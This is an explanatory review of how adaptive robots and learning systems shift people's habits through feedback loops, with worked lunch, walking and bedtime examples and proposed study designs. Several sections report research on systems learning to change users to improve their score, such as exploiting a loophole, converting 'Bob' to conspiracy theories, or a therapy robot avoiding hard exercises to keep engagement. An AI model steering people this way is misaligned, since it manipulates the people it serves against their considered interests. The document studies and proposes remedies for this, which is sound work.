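Memory makes it harder to guarantee that retraining will settle. Brown and colleagues give a simple case in which the outcome depends equally strongly on the previous outcome and the new prediction. Without memory, retraining would settle if the strength of this dependence were below 1, but with memory it has to be below a half, or the predictions keep growing.

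Each day, 95% of the gap between the person's lunch habit and the serving time remains, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case. The robot and the person do settle on a time, but which time depends on where they started and how fast each one moved. If the robot stopped learning with the serving time anywhere between 12:00 and 12:30, the person's habit would eventually match it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a system can predict people well by learning what they already do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. The 20% robot closes 20 minutes of the gap by learning and ten by steering, while the 5% robot closes ten by learning and 20 by steering.

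Researchers also distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the smallest error once people have responded to it. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, stability is easy to check because it only takes data collected while the current model is in use. To check that a model is optimal, researchers need to know how people would respond to every alternative. Searching for an optimal model would not help here, because the error doesn't take into account that the person used to eat at 12:30. Serving times of 12:00, 12:10 and 12:20 can all reach an error of zero, so all three are optimal by this standard.

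Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions no matter how the predictions affect people's outcomes. When predictions are calibrated, events given a 70% chance, for example, happen 70% of the time. But Perdomo also proves that such predictions can be useless.

Suppose a person goes for a walk whenever a robot predicts a 100% chance that they will, stays at home whenever it predicts a 0% chance, and otherwise flips a coin. If the robot predicts a 50% chance every day, it is perfectly calibrated but can never distinguish the days the person walks from the days they stay at home. If it predicts a 100% chance every day, it is always right, because its prediction leads the person to walk. We can't learn from either result whether the person wanted to go.

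### When changing people improves the score

The lunch robot just follows the meals and doesn't try to change anyone. But a learning system can also come to change people because doing so improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The title refers to a change in a system's data that the system itself causes.

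In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that were both zero on average, so the best prediction was zero each time. The researchers added a loophole that made one number less variable, and so easier to predict, from then on if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the other.

Ordinary training did not teach the program to exploit the loophole, because it corrected the program only for its current errors. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. They did not change the definition of a good score, but the programs now often exploited the loophole, because a copy that had predicted too high early on could have a better score by the time the copies were compared.

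Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where they had programmed the users' interests to respond to what the recommender showed them. Population-based training made those interests shift earlier, faster and further. We can't tell from the simulation how large the effect would be with real readers.

A robot company could create the same pressure by comparing versions of its product. Suppose one version of the lunch robot beeps until the person comes, which moves the meal 90% of the way from the person's usual time to the serving time, instead of halfway. The first meal is at 12:03, and the error is three minutes instead of 15. If the learning rates are still 20% for the robot and 10% for the habit, the serving time and the habit both settle at about 12:05. This version is more accurate every day for the first month, but it moves the habit by about 25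 minutes instead of ten. A company that kept the more accurate version would, perhaps unknowingly, be choosing the one that changes people more.

Removing the reward for changing people would not stop all change, since the original lunch robot changes people without one. Rewarding a robot for keeping people the same would be a mistake because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, preferences sometimes change for good reasons, such as new evidence or a convincing argument.

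### Which preferences should the robot satisfy?

If a designer told the robot to satisfy the person's preferences instead of predicting meals, the designer would still have to decide which preference counts. The person preferred 12:30 in the spring and prefers 12:20 in the summer, partly because of the robot.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to describe this. Alongside the physical state *s*, their model has a cognitive state *θ*, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one and bad according to another. The system's action can change both *s* and *θ*:

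P(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores -100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each one at 100 points. If the system adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at the time, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so the best policy is to convert him.

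Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it causes other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him that way, even if he later begins to have doubts. This approach can also make people miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to loathe it.

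Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
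| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, counting only the next step | Still rewards influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
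| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

No planning horizon is safe in every case. A system that planned only one step ahead would protect Bob, because it would count the initial loss from showing him the first conspiracy theory but none of the later gains. But it would also encourage clickbait, which attracts people at first and erodes their trust later. Planning further ahead solves the clickbait problem but again rewards the system for converting Bob.

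The most promising objective for the lunch robot allows it to influence someone only if every possible version of that person would prefer the result to having no robot. Suppose a warm plate is worth 5 points, and each minute between the meal and the person's preferred time subtracts 0.2 points. Without the robot, the person eats at 12:30 and has no warm plate.

With lunch at 12:20, someone who prefers 12:30 gets 5 − 2 = 3 points, compared with 0 without the robot. Someone who has come to prefer 12:20 gets 5, compared with −2 without the robot. Both would keep it. If lunch had stayed at 12:00, someone who prefers 12:30 would get 5 − 6 = −1 and be better off without the robot. But by then the person would have come to prefer 12:00 and be happy with it, so if the robot's makers surveyed only satisfied owners at the end, they would never hear the objection.

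This calculation assumes that the designers know both sets of preferences and what would have happened without the robot. Carroll and colleagues make similar assumptions throughout, and argue that these strengthen their conclusion because the ambiguity remains even with full knowledge. The same assumptions mean that their examples can't show how often real systems change people in this way.

### What could go wrong with a personalised robot

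In a July 2026 analysis, Andriella and colleagues look for unintended effects in robots that build a model of one person. A robot can reduce someone's autonomy without forcing them to do anything. If it always acts first, the person has fewer decisions to make and may lose confidence in making them. The robot's designers may count this as a success, because the person is putting in less effort and complying more often.

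A robot's mistaken model of a person can be self-confirming in a similar way. Suppose a rehabilitation robot underestimates a patient and sets easy exercises. The patient completes them all, as the robot predicted. Each success makes the robot more confident in its estimate, and nobody finds out that the patient could have done harder exercises. The mistake may come from too little data or from a stereotype about the patient's age or disability.

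Andriella and colleagues define manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings mainly to serve the system's or designer's goals, at the expense of what people would want on reflection. This can happen unintentionally. For example, a therapy robot rewarded for keeping patients engaged might learn to avoid the difficult exercises they need. Measuring engagement wouldn't reveal the problem, because the robot is maximising engagement.

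These mechanisms are plausible, but the analysis is based on expert debates and earlier literature and does not measure how often they occur. One of its few concrete cases is an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. Andriella and colleagues also suspect that researchers in the field look for benefits more often than for harms, so a lack of reported harm is only weak evidence that there is none.

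Companies are already designing robots to change habits. Fox News reported in 2026 on the Familiar, a pet-like robot from a company co-founded by Colin Angle, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba. Over time, it could learn when a household eats dinner and nudge someone who has been scrolling through bad news. The company has not announced a price or release date, so there is no evidence yet of how living with one affects people's routines.

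### Does a body make a robot more persuasive?

A robot might change habits more than an app because it is physically present. Andriella and colleagues review studies that give this idea some support. In healthcare, people showed more trust and followed instructions more when a robot gave the instructions than when a tablet did. Students also learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a robot in the room than when it was on a screen or was only a voice.

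Other studies in the review found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a virtual version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker. But in the comparison with a virtual version, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. In the comparison with a speaker, people were more willing to keep using the robot after it failed. A physical body may therefore matter more over time than on the first day, and a study with only one session would not detect this.

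*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants searched for targets on a screen, and whenever they asked to stop, a human or robot coach urged them to keep practising. People carried on for up to 11 minutes at a robot's request, though they complied less than with a human coach. The robots included a modified Roomba, but compliance varied little with how human the robot looked or whether it was in the room or on video.

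A robot can get people to keep going with a tedious task. Much of this effect may come from the setting rather than the robot's body, since people in an experiment often do what they are asked.

### When the robot is wrong

Evidence on conformity comes closer to showing unintended change, because people adopt something they would have rejected on their own. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students solved a geometry problem with a robot called Furhat. All of them had found evidence for the correct answer before the robot proposed a wrong one and argued for it. Three students agreed with the robot immediately, 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

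The researchers designed the robot's argument to sound plausible, and the robot spoke in a neutral tone without expressing doubt. During the debate, the students who gave in seemed to grow less sure of themselves and trust the robot more. But every student met the same robot, so the experiment can't show whether a classmate or a written explanation would have persuaded fewer of them. It also didn't test whether the students who gave in still believed the wrong answer a week later.

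Children in groups can be much harder to influence. Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Who will you imitate?*, had 72 children aged 9 to 14 play a miming game in groups of four with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot waved and drove an imaginary car in the usual way but mimed some other actions oddly. For "fly", it tilted its outstretched arms like a gliding plane instead of flapping them.

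The children mostly ignored the odd gestures and copied each other. They were significantly more likely to copy the robot when the children who moved first had copied it. Making the robot the leader was therefore not enough to make them follow it. These children had been learning to program Nao, so they may have been less impressed by it than others would be.

The two results are compatible. A student alone with a hard problem and a robot that gives reasons has little else to rely on, whereas a child who is miming flying already knows how to do it and can also look at three classmates.

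Age probably matters too. González-Oliveras and colleagues report that children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies but not all. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (2023) also cites conflicting results. In one experiment, people did not conform to a group of robots that were unanimously wrong, but in others both children and adults conformed.

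However, agreeing with a robot for a few minutes is not a habit. Only 11 of the 50 works on human-AI collaboration that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed people for more than one episode. Persuasion research can show how a change might start, but it provides little evidence about which changes last.

### Skills that people stop practising

Andriella and colleagues also warn that people may lose skills when a robot does too much for them. This seems likely, but direct measurements with household robots are hard to find. The two closest cases so far involve other devices, and neither is exactly a lost skill.

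In Poggensee and Collins's exoskeleton experiment, restarting the tuning every morning seemed to hold back the wearers' learning, but they did not lose a skill they already had.

Some owners of learning thermostats stopped checking them and no longer understood how they worked. They could presumably have relearned how to run them in an afternoon. Someone who has not cooked for five years might need longer, and someone recovering from a stroke might not get the ability back.

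A loss of skill also matters more if the robot might disappear. Andriella and colleagues note that a person who has come to rely on a robot may suddenly lose capability and confidence when someone takes it away. But Brian Marquis, who has dementia and depends on a robot's prompts to wash, might otherwise depend on his wife, so relying on the robot could still give him more independence than he had before.

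### Don't all tools change habits?

A canteen that opens at 12:00 also changes when people eat. Like the robot that never learns in the lunch example, it moves the habit by the full 30 minutes, while the 20% robot moves it by only ten. Anyone who accepts the canteen therefore needs a reason other than the shift itself to object to the robot.

The canteen's opening time is on the door, so people know they are adjusting to it and can bring sandwiches if they don't want to. But the robot appears to be adjusting to them, so they have less reason to notice that their own habit has changed.

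But a hidden change can be harmless. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. It changes the data it learns from, because drivers brake when warned and the predicted crash doesn't happen. Some drivers may also start keeping a longer distance without noticing, and few people would object to that. An obvious change can also be harmful, as when the care home resident could not sleep without the robotic seal.

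How hard a change is to reverse is also an unreliable test of whether it is bad. Learning to read is hard to undo, and almost everybody is glad of it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob goes back to normal as soon as the system leaves him alone, but converting him still seems wrong.

A better question is whether the change goes against what the person would want if they understood the robot's effect and had time to think about it. By this standard, the collision warning is acceptable, but a therapy robot that avoids necessary exercises is not. Two people can also reach different conclusions about the same robot.

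But considered wishes can change too. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. She may have given in to temptation or sensibly decided that she had been too strict. We can't tell which from the numbers in such a model. If the system had introduced Bob to opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same rewards could describe a man who hated the first performance he saw and is now grateful for it.

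Asking people before and after a habit changes whether they accept the change often helps in judging it. If they would accept it both times, as with a warm lunch ten minutes early, there is little to object to. If they accept it only afterwards, the robot's influence may have produced their approval, so someone has to look at how they changed their minds. A good argument or a fair trial of something new is a better reason to change one's mind than endless repetition.

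Hidden and irreversible changes deserve extra caution, even though being hidden or irreversible doesn't make a change harmful in itself. People can't object to a change they haven't noticed, and objecting is little use if they can't undo it.

The same arithmetic can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Suppose a robot suggests a 30-minute daily walk to someone who usually walks for an hour, and both adjust at the same rates as in the lunch example. They settle at 50 minutes if the robot learns at 20%, and at 40 minutes if it learns at 5%. Once they settle, the robot predicts the walks perfectly in both cases, but the person gets less exercise than before.

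## How can the loop between a person and a robot be tested?

A person may not notice that their daily walk has shrunk from an hour to 50 minutes, and the robot's log will show no error. Researchers could detect the change by recording the person's walks before the robot arrives and for months afterwards, but they rarely study people and adaptive machines this way.

In their 2026 review, Moghaddam and Alipour coded 50 works on adaptive human-AI collaboration by who adapts:

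- nobody, in 23 works
- only the people, in 12
- only the AI system, in 8
- both, in 7

Even seven may be too high a count, because it includes *SIL*, which measured only the robot's side, and a theoretical work on how whole populations and AI change together. The counts also don't show how common such research is, because Moghaddam and Alipour aimed to cover every kind of mechanism rather than every study, and they stopped searching when new works no longer added new categories.

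Moghaddam and Alipour found almost no tests of whether a person and a machine do better together as they adapt to each other. Most tests measure how well a system senses people, or how a single decision turns out. They recommend keeping the same partners together over repeated sessions, comparing each result with what the better partner achieves alone, and tracking how much people rely on the system. These measures would show whether the partnership improves, but they could still miss the shorter walks because they don't record what the person used to do.

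### Scores that rise while a habit drifts

Suppose the makers of the walking robot judge it by how often the person goes out, how satisfied the person is, and how accurately the robot predicts each walk. All three scores rise while the walks get shorter. The person goes out more often because a shorter walk is easier to fit into the day, and they rate the robot highly because they are pleased to be going out more. The robot's predictions improve as the two settle on 50-minute walks.

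To find out whether the person or the robot has changed, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on the robot, such as a step counter that runs before, during and after the robot's stay. Few researchers seem to be looking for harmful effects. Yang and Guadarrama Olvera (2024), in *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction*, found that researchers had discussed various benefits of personalised robots but still needed to investigate possible harms.

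Comparing the days when the robot acted with the days when it didn't can also mislead, because the robot chooses when to act. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) gives the example of a robot in a public venue that makes bigger movements when the neighbouring exhibits are quiet. Visitors have less to distract them then, so the bigger movements would seem to hold their attention even if the movements had no effect. Similarly, a robot that reminds people to go to bed only when they are up late would seem to cause late nights.

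Researchers can correct for such causes if they have recorded them. Random assignment also deals with the ones they haven't thought of.

### Before the robot arrives and after it leaves

A baseline period shows how much a person's behaviour changes without the robot. A removal period shows how much of any later change depends on the robot being there. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) used both with autistic children aged 6 to 12. For a month, a tabletop robot led each child and a caregiver through half an hour of games a day. It made a game harder when the child got more than 75% of answers right and easier when the child got less than 25% right.

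A researcher tested the children's joint attention, which includes following another person's gaze, without the robot present. The average scores of the nine children in this analysis were:

| When | Score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| The day it arrived | 15.7 |
| Its last day, about 30 days later | 20.9 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.2 |

Scores fell slightly in the first month, but not significantly, so the children were probably not already improving before the robot arrived. They gained 5.2 points while they had the robot and lost about half of that in the month after it left. The final score was no longer significantly higher than on the day the robot arrived (p = 0.083).

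These children lost a benefit as their scores went back towards the old level, whereas someone whose bedtime had drifted would recover an old habit by going back. But a bedtime might also go back because the school holidays had ended, so a test that removes the robot needs comparison households observed over the same months. Scassellati and colleagues had none, and they call for randomised trials. Their design also can't separate the effect of the robot's adjustments from the effect of the daily half hour with a caregiver.

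Researchers can't make up for a missing baseline by watching more closely later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes between predicting how a user's preferences will change from now on and estimating what they would have been under a different system from the start. If a person's bedtime shifts in the robot's first month and then stays the same, researchers who start measuring in the second month will find no change.

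### Freezing what the robot has learned

Some researchers give one group a robot that keeps learning and another group the same robot with its learning switched off. Any difference between the groups then comes from the learning rather than from having a robot. CB2's helpers and the exoskeleton wearers took part in such tests, which lasted from one session to several days.

*Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022) describes a social version of this test, in which a robot called Pepper followed a fixed script in one round and kept adjusting to the participant's facial expressions in another. The session took about 50 minutes, too short for a habit to change. The scripted robot also ignored emotions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of responding to feelings. In a cleaner test, the robot would respond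 to facial expressions in both rounds but keep learning in only one.

The test also depends on when the robot is frozen. A robot frozen on its first day keeps its factory settings, while one frozen after a month has adapted to the person but no longer adjusts as they change. If the person's habit keeps shifting towards the frozen robot's schedule, the person is adapting to the robot. No long home study seems to have tried this. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* compared frozen and changing memories, but it used recorded video, so the person could not react.

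### Giving someone another person's robot

A team can improve because the robot has learned to suit the person or because the person has become better at the task. Swapping robots between people helps separate these two causes.

In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), a person and a robot arm tilted a tray to roll a ball through a gap and into a hole. Each controlled one direction of tilt, so neither could complete the task alone. Seven people each practised 80 times with their own copy of the learning software. The researchers then stopped the software from learning and had each person play with their own copy and four copies trained by other people. The participants did not know that their own copy was among the five.

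Three people did consistently well with their own copy of the software and significantly worse with one of the others. Three of the remaining four did better with that unfamiliar copy than with their own. These three could evidently play well, but their own copies had learned poorly.

The swap was not entirely fair, because Shafti and colleagues had chosen three of the unfamiliar copies for their good results, and an expert had trained the fourth for 160 games. Some people may have done better with an unfamiliar copy just because it played better. Exchanging the seven participants' copies at random would avoid this bias.

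*Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) uses a related design, in which some teams' robots start with a transferred policy and others don't. In the example games, one team of each kind failed at first and succeeded by the seventh batch, but the team with the transferred policy took a shorter path. The design tests whether starting with a transferred policy helps, but not whether a robot that has adapted to one person suits another.

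Swapping robots between homes could also show whether they steer people's habits. Suppose someone who goes to bed at 10:30 gets a robot that has learned from someone who goes to bed at 11:30. If bedtimes move later in homes that get robots from later sleepers, but not in homes that get robots from other early sleepers, the robots are probably responsible. No home study of this kind seems to exist. Researchers would need permission from each robot's previous user, because the robot's timing would reveal when that person goes to bed.

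### Varying how fast the robot learns

If the loop changes people's habits, the size of the change should depend on how fast the robot learns. In the lunch example, the person's habit shifted more when the robot learned more slowly. A study could test this by assigning robots with different learning rates to homes at random. A new job or a change of season could also shift a habit, but those shifts should not be larger, on average, in the homes with slower robots. If habits did shift more in those homes, that would be strong evidence that the loop was changing them.

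Researchers have varied the machine's learning speed in cursor games and muscle-signal interfaces, but apparently not in a household robot. To isolate the person's part, Waggoner suggests random changes to the machine and longer experiments with fewer resets, which could separate temporary adjustments from lasting ones.

### Deleting memories and replaying the days

Wang and Srivastava tested whether a robot's memories of the first illness in a simulated household helped it during the second. They deleted those memories and replayed the simulation. The simulated residents do the same things in every replay, so this method isolates the effect of one period of experience, which is hard to do any other way.

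A robot without some of its memories would act differently, and real people would react to that. Replaying a real household's log can therefore show what the robot would have predicted without those memories, but not what the household would have done. Researchers could delete some of a robot's memories in a real home and watch what happens next, but no published study seems to have done so.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) replayed real behaviour to test a recommender system rather than a robot. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos as a real user. One account then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top one.

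Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied 125 users and found that following the recommendations led, on average, to less partisan videos than the users had actually watched. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. They conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

However, earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences, and the comparison counts any such effect as the user's own taste. The method shows what YouTube recommends to a person with a given history, but not how that history developed.

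A second experiment measured how quickly the system's recommendations change when viewing habits do. After accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 views but stayed longer on the homepage. A similar test could show how long a home robot keeps acting on an old routine after the person's routine changes.

### Putting a number on influence

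Several measures of influence compare behaviour with and without the robot, usually in traffic and over a few seconds. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) has software forecast a driver's path twice, once with knowledge of another car's path and once without. The gap between the forecasts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

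Here *p* is the probability of each possible behaviour *x* when the software is given the other car's path, and *q* is the probability when it isn't. For example, if the software puts the chance of braking at 20% without the path and 80% with it, D = 0.8 log₂ 4 + 0.2 log₂ ¼ = 1.2 bits.

*Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) compares two forecasts of how people will move, one that includes the robot's influence and one that leaves it out. The robot then looks for a plan that keeps the difference between the forecasts small, so that it disturbs people less.

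Both methods compare two predictions rather than two real situations. If two drivers brake for the same red light, knowing what one does helps predict what the other does, even though neither influences the other.

The same problem affects transfer entropy, which measures how much better the person's next movement can be predicted from both the person's and the robot's past movements than from the person's alone. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to find which movements of a remotely controlled robot affected people during a conversation. Transfer entropy can identify moments worth testing, but a test with random robot actions would give better evidence of cause.

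Other researchers measure how far people depart from their normal behaviour. Sagheb and colleagues cite *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) as an example and object that not every departure is meaningful. A driver who brakes 80% of the time in ordinary traffic but only 20% of the time near a considerate robot car also scores 1.2 bits, although the robot has made the trip easier. The score measures how much behaviour changed, not whether anyone is worse off. Comparing rewards instead of paths would help, but *Surprise Potential* points out that researchers would then have to know what each driver wants.

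Sagheb and colleagues count a change only if the robot gains from it, so as to exclude meaningless changes. This requirement is too narrow for unintended shaping. If someone gives up cooking because a robot is always in the way, the habit has changed even if the robot gains nothing. For a household robot, it would be more useful to report the change in ordinary units, such as minutes of walking, and to ask separately whether the person accepts it.

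### A study of a reminder robot

Xu and colleagues placed reminder robots in eight homes for about four days. The following study could test whether such a robot changes a habit.

Each household has one adult volunteer and an electric toothbrush that records when they brush in the evening. For four weeks there is no robot. The researchers then assign each household at random to one of three groups for 12 weeks:

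| Group | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Learning | Reminds the person to brush, at first 30 minutes before their usual time. Each night it moves the reminder 20% of the way towards the time they actually brushed. |
| Frozen | Gives the same reminder but never changes the time. |
| Silent | Chats and tells jokes but gives no reminders. |

Then the robot leaves, and the toothbrush keeps recording for eight more weeks.

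The main outcome is the change in average brushing time from the 20 weeknights before the robot arrives to the first 10 weeknights after it leaves. Nobody gets a reminder on any of those nights, so the times reflect the person's habit rather than their response to the robot. Comparing the learning group with the silent group shows whether the reminders changed the habit, and comparing the learning group with the frozen group shows how much the robot's learning increased or reduced that change. The last six weeks show whether people return to their old brushing times.

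The researchers would also record prediction errors and satisfaction to check whether both improve while the habit changes. Both reminding robots would skip the reminder on one randomly chosen weeknight each week, to give some indication of the habit without a reminder while the robot is still there.

The number of households needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*²/*δ*²

where *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of the main outcome across households. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*.

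Suppose brushing times vary independently from night to night with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the true changes differ between households with a standard deviation of 9 minutes. Then *σ*² = 40²/20 + 40²/10 + 9² = 321, so *σ* is about 18 minutes. To detect a difference of ten minutes, the study needs 51 households per group. Detecting a difference of five minutes would take four times as many. Both standard deviations are guesses, and the researchers should replace them with real figures after the first four weeks.

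Results from the same person on different nights are not independent, so 30 nights from one person don't count as 30 people. Similarly, the questions within one household were not independent in Wang and Srivastava's study, so they compared whole households.

Some households will also drop out. Scassellati and colleagues enrolled 14 families but had usable joint attention scores from only nine children of the right age. At that rate of loss, the reminder study would have to recruit 80 households per group, or 240 in all.

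That is far more than usual. In the randomised trials covered by *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, the median sample was 24 people and the largest was 45. Under the assumptions above, a study with 12 people per group could reliably detect only differences of about 21 minutes or more. Even if it found no significant drift, the robot could have moved everyone's bedtime by 15 minutes. A company with thousands of robots in homes could run a larger test by varying only the software, if its customers agreed.

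Dropout can also hide harm. If the people whose bedtimes moved most send their robots back, the remaining households will show little drift. The toothbrushes should keep recording after a household returns its robot, and the analysis should keep every household in its original group.

The Atlanta families' use of their vacuums took two months to settle down, so twelve weeks with the robot leaves a month of data after that. A shorter study might measure only how people treat a new gadget. But steady use doesn't prove that the novelty has gone. In the study by Scassellati and colleagues, sessions averaged 27 minutes at the start of the month and 25 near the end, but the families had agreed to daily half-hour sessions.

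### Trying it on simulated people

Researchers can use a simulated household to check the reminder study before recruiting any families. Simulation costs almost nothing, has no dropouts and lets them repeat the same month with ten different robots. They could program a drift of exactly ten minutes and see whether their analysis recovers it. They could then program no drift and see how often the analysis detects one anyway.

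Simulated people can't show how much real people would drift, because they adapt only in the ways their programmers allow. For example, one of the simulated drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' 2022 study predicts that the car will repeat its average path from the last three encounters. This lets it learn what the car usually does, but it can't get annoyed, talk to a neighbour or choose another road.

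Training the simulation on real behaviour doesn't fully solve this. Sagheb and colleagues also built simulated drivers from the highway encounters in their in-person study, 12 for each of ten people. They ran these simulated drivers for 100 encounters, although the data didn't cover how people behave after the twelfth.

How fast a virtual user learns also depends on how the simulation is designed. The virtual user in *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* needed about 162 million practice steps to approach its best performance when it kept what it had learned in an earlier phase, and about 260 million when it started from scratch. These figures don't show how fast a person would learn.

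A test that uses a language model may not give the same result twice. Wang and Srivastava gave a model exactly the same prompts in two runs, with settings chosen to remove randomness. The scores for choosing the right room first still differed by 1.9 percentage points on average, and by 6.3 in one household. A small difference between two simulated robots may therefore be noise.

Simulations are most useful for ruling out harmful robots. If a simulated reminder robot pushes bedtimes two hours later under several plausible rules for how people adapt, researchers have good reason not to put it in a home. But a robot that does no harm in simulation may still do harm in a home, because people may adapt in ways that nobody programmed.

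### Looking for harm without causing much

A test for harmful drift may give some people a robot that changes them for the worse. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a habit that is easy to change back, which is one reason to study toothbrushing rather than meals or medicine. They can also set limits in advance, so that the robot could stop its reminders if the average time of day when someone brushes moves by more than 45 minutes or if they report sleeping badly. Someone outside the research team should check the data every week, because participants may not notice the change and the researchers may want to see how far it goes.

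Consent is harder. People who know that the study is about drifting bedtimes may guard against the drift and make the robot look safer than it is. But hiding the risk would deny them a real choice. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that the reminders may change when they go to bed, but wait until the end to reveal which robots were learning. Afterwards, the researchers should show people their own records and help anyone who wants their old bedtime back.

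A long study also collects a detailed record of someone's private life. Xu and colleagues told families when the robot would take pictures, agreed with them on where it could go, and gave it a privacy mode. Some participants still found it intrusive. For longer studies, Xu and colleagues suggest letting families see the data the robot has captured.

Taking the robot away can also do harm. Brian Marquis relies on a robot's prompts to wash, and two months without it could be worse for him than any drift the researchers were looking for. With people like him, researchers could instead deliver the robots at randomly chosen times and compare households that have one with those still waiting.

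## What can designers and regulators do to keep the loop in the person's interest?

A test like the reminder study would show how far a robot has moved someone's bedtime, but only after the change has happened. Researchers have proposed ways to limit such drift in advance, but they have tried few of these methods in homes. The best evidence again comes from thermostats.

### Telling the device what not to learn

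After their interviews with Nest owners, Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which the device learns from everything people do unless they mark an action as unusual. The family with the pregnant guest could have turned the temperature down and flagged the change to keep it out of the schedule.

A few unusual days can cause a lasting drift. Suppose the lunch robot and its owner have both settled on 12:30, but then guests come for three days and everyone eats at 1:30. If the robot moves its serving time 20% of the way towards each meal, it will be serving at 12:59 when the guests leave, while the owner's habit is still 12:30. If both then adjust at the same rates as in the earlier example, they will meet at about 12:40, ten minutes later than before the visit. Flagging those three meals as exceptions would have prevented this.

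Such a button would be easy to program, but Yang and Newman point out that people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, and it isn't clear when to ask them afterwards. They left the idea for others to test. Flagging also doesn't prevent drift on ordinary days, because someone who eats at 12:15 because the plate has arrived has no reason to flag the meal.

### Explaining a little at a time

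Nest owners rarely wanted to study how their thermostat learned, and wondered about it mainly when something went wrong. Yang and Newman therefore suggest "incidental intelligibility", adding small explanations to things people already do. For example, when someone turns up the heat, the thermostat could show that it will do the same tomorrow. Each explanation would take a little of the person's attention.

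In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues mocked up this idea. Eleven people acted out winter scenes with 15 phone-screen prototypes of an imaginary thermostat that predicts how comfortable they are. In one scene, the person is ill and cold, but the thermostat suggests lowering the temperature. One prototype responded to such mistakes with a message about its limitations, and two others did nothing. Acting out a scene can show how people react to a message, but not whether they understand a real thermostat better after living with it for a year.

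Yang and Newman's remaining proposal is "constrained engagement", meaning that people should think about a device occasionally, but not so much that they couldn't manage dozens of them. They thought the Nest mostly achieved this, because its energy record was pleasant to check and the savings came largely from people who checked it. In the follow-up a year later, however, many owners had stopped looking. A device could regain their attention when it matters, for instance by messaging them when its schedule has shifted by more than half an hour.

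### Suggesting a schedule instead of imposing one

Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, describe a system called ThermoCoach that asks before it changes anything:

1. Motion sensors and Bluetooth tags record when people are at home for six weeks.
2. The software estimates how likely the home is to be occupied at each time of day. It drafts three schedules that use less cooling when the home is usually empty.
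3. It emails these to the household next to the current schedule, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a note about comfort.
4. The household activates a schedule with one click, edits it first or ignores the email.

Researchers tested ThermoCoach in the summer of 2014 in homes with Nest thermostats. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, a second let the Nest learn a schedule, and a third programmed it by hand and also received ThermoCoach's suggestions. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that only programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group with automatic learning.

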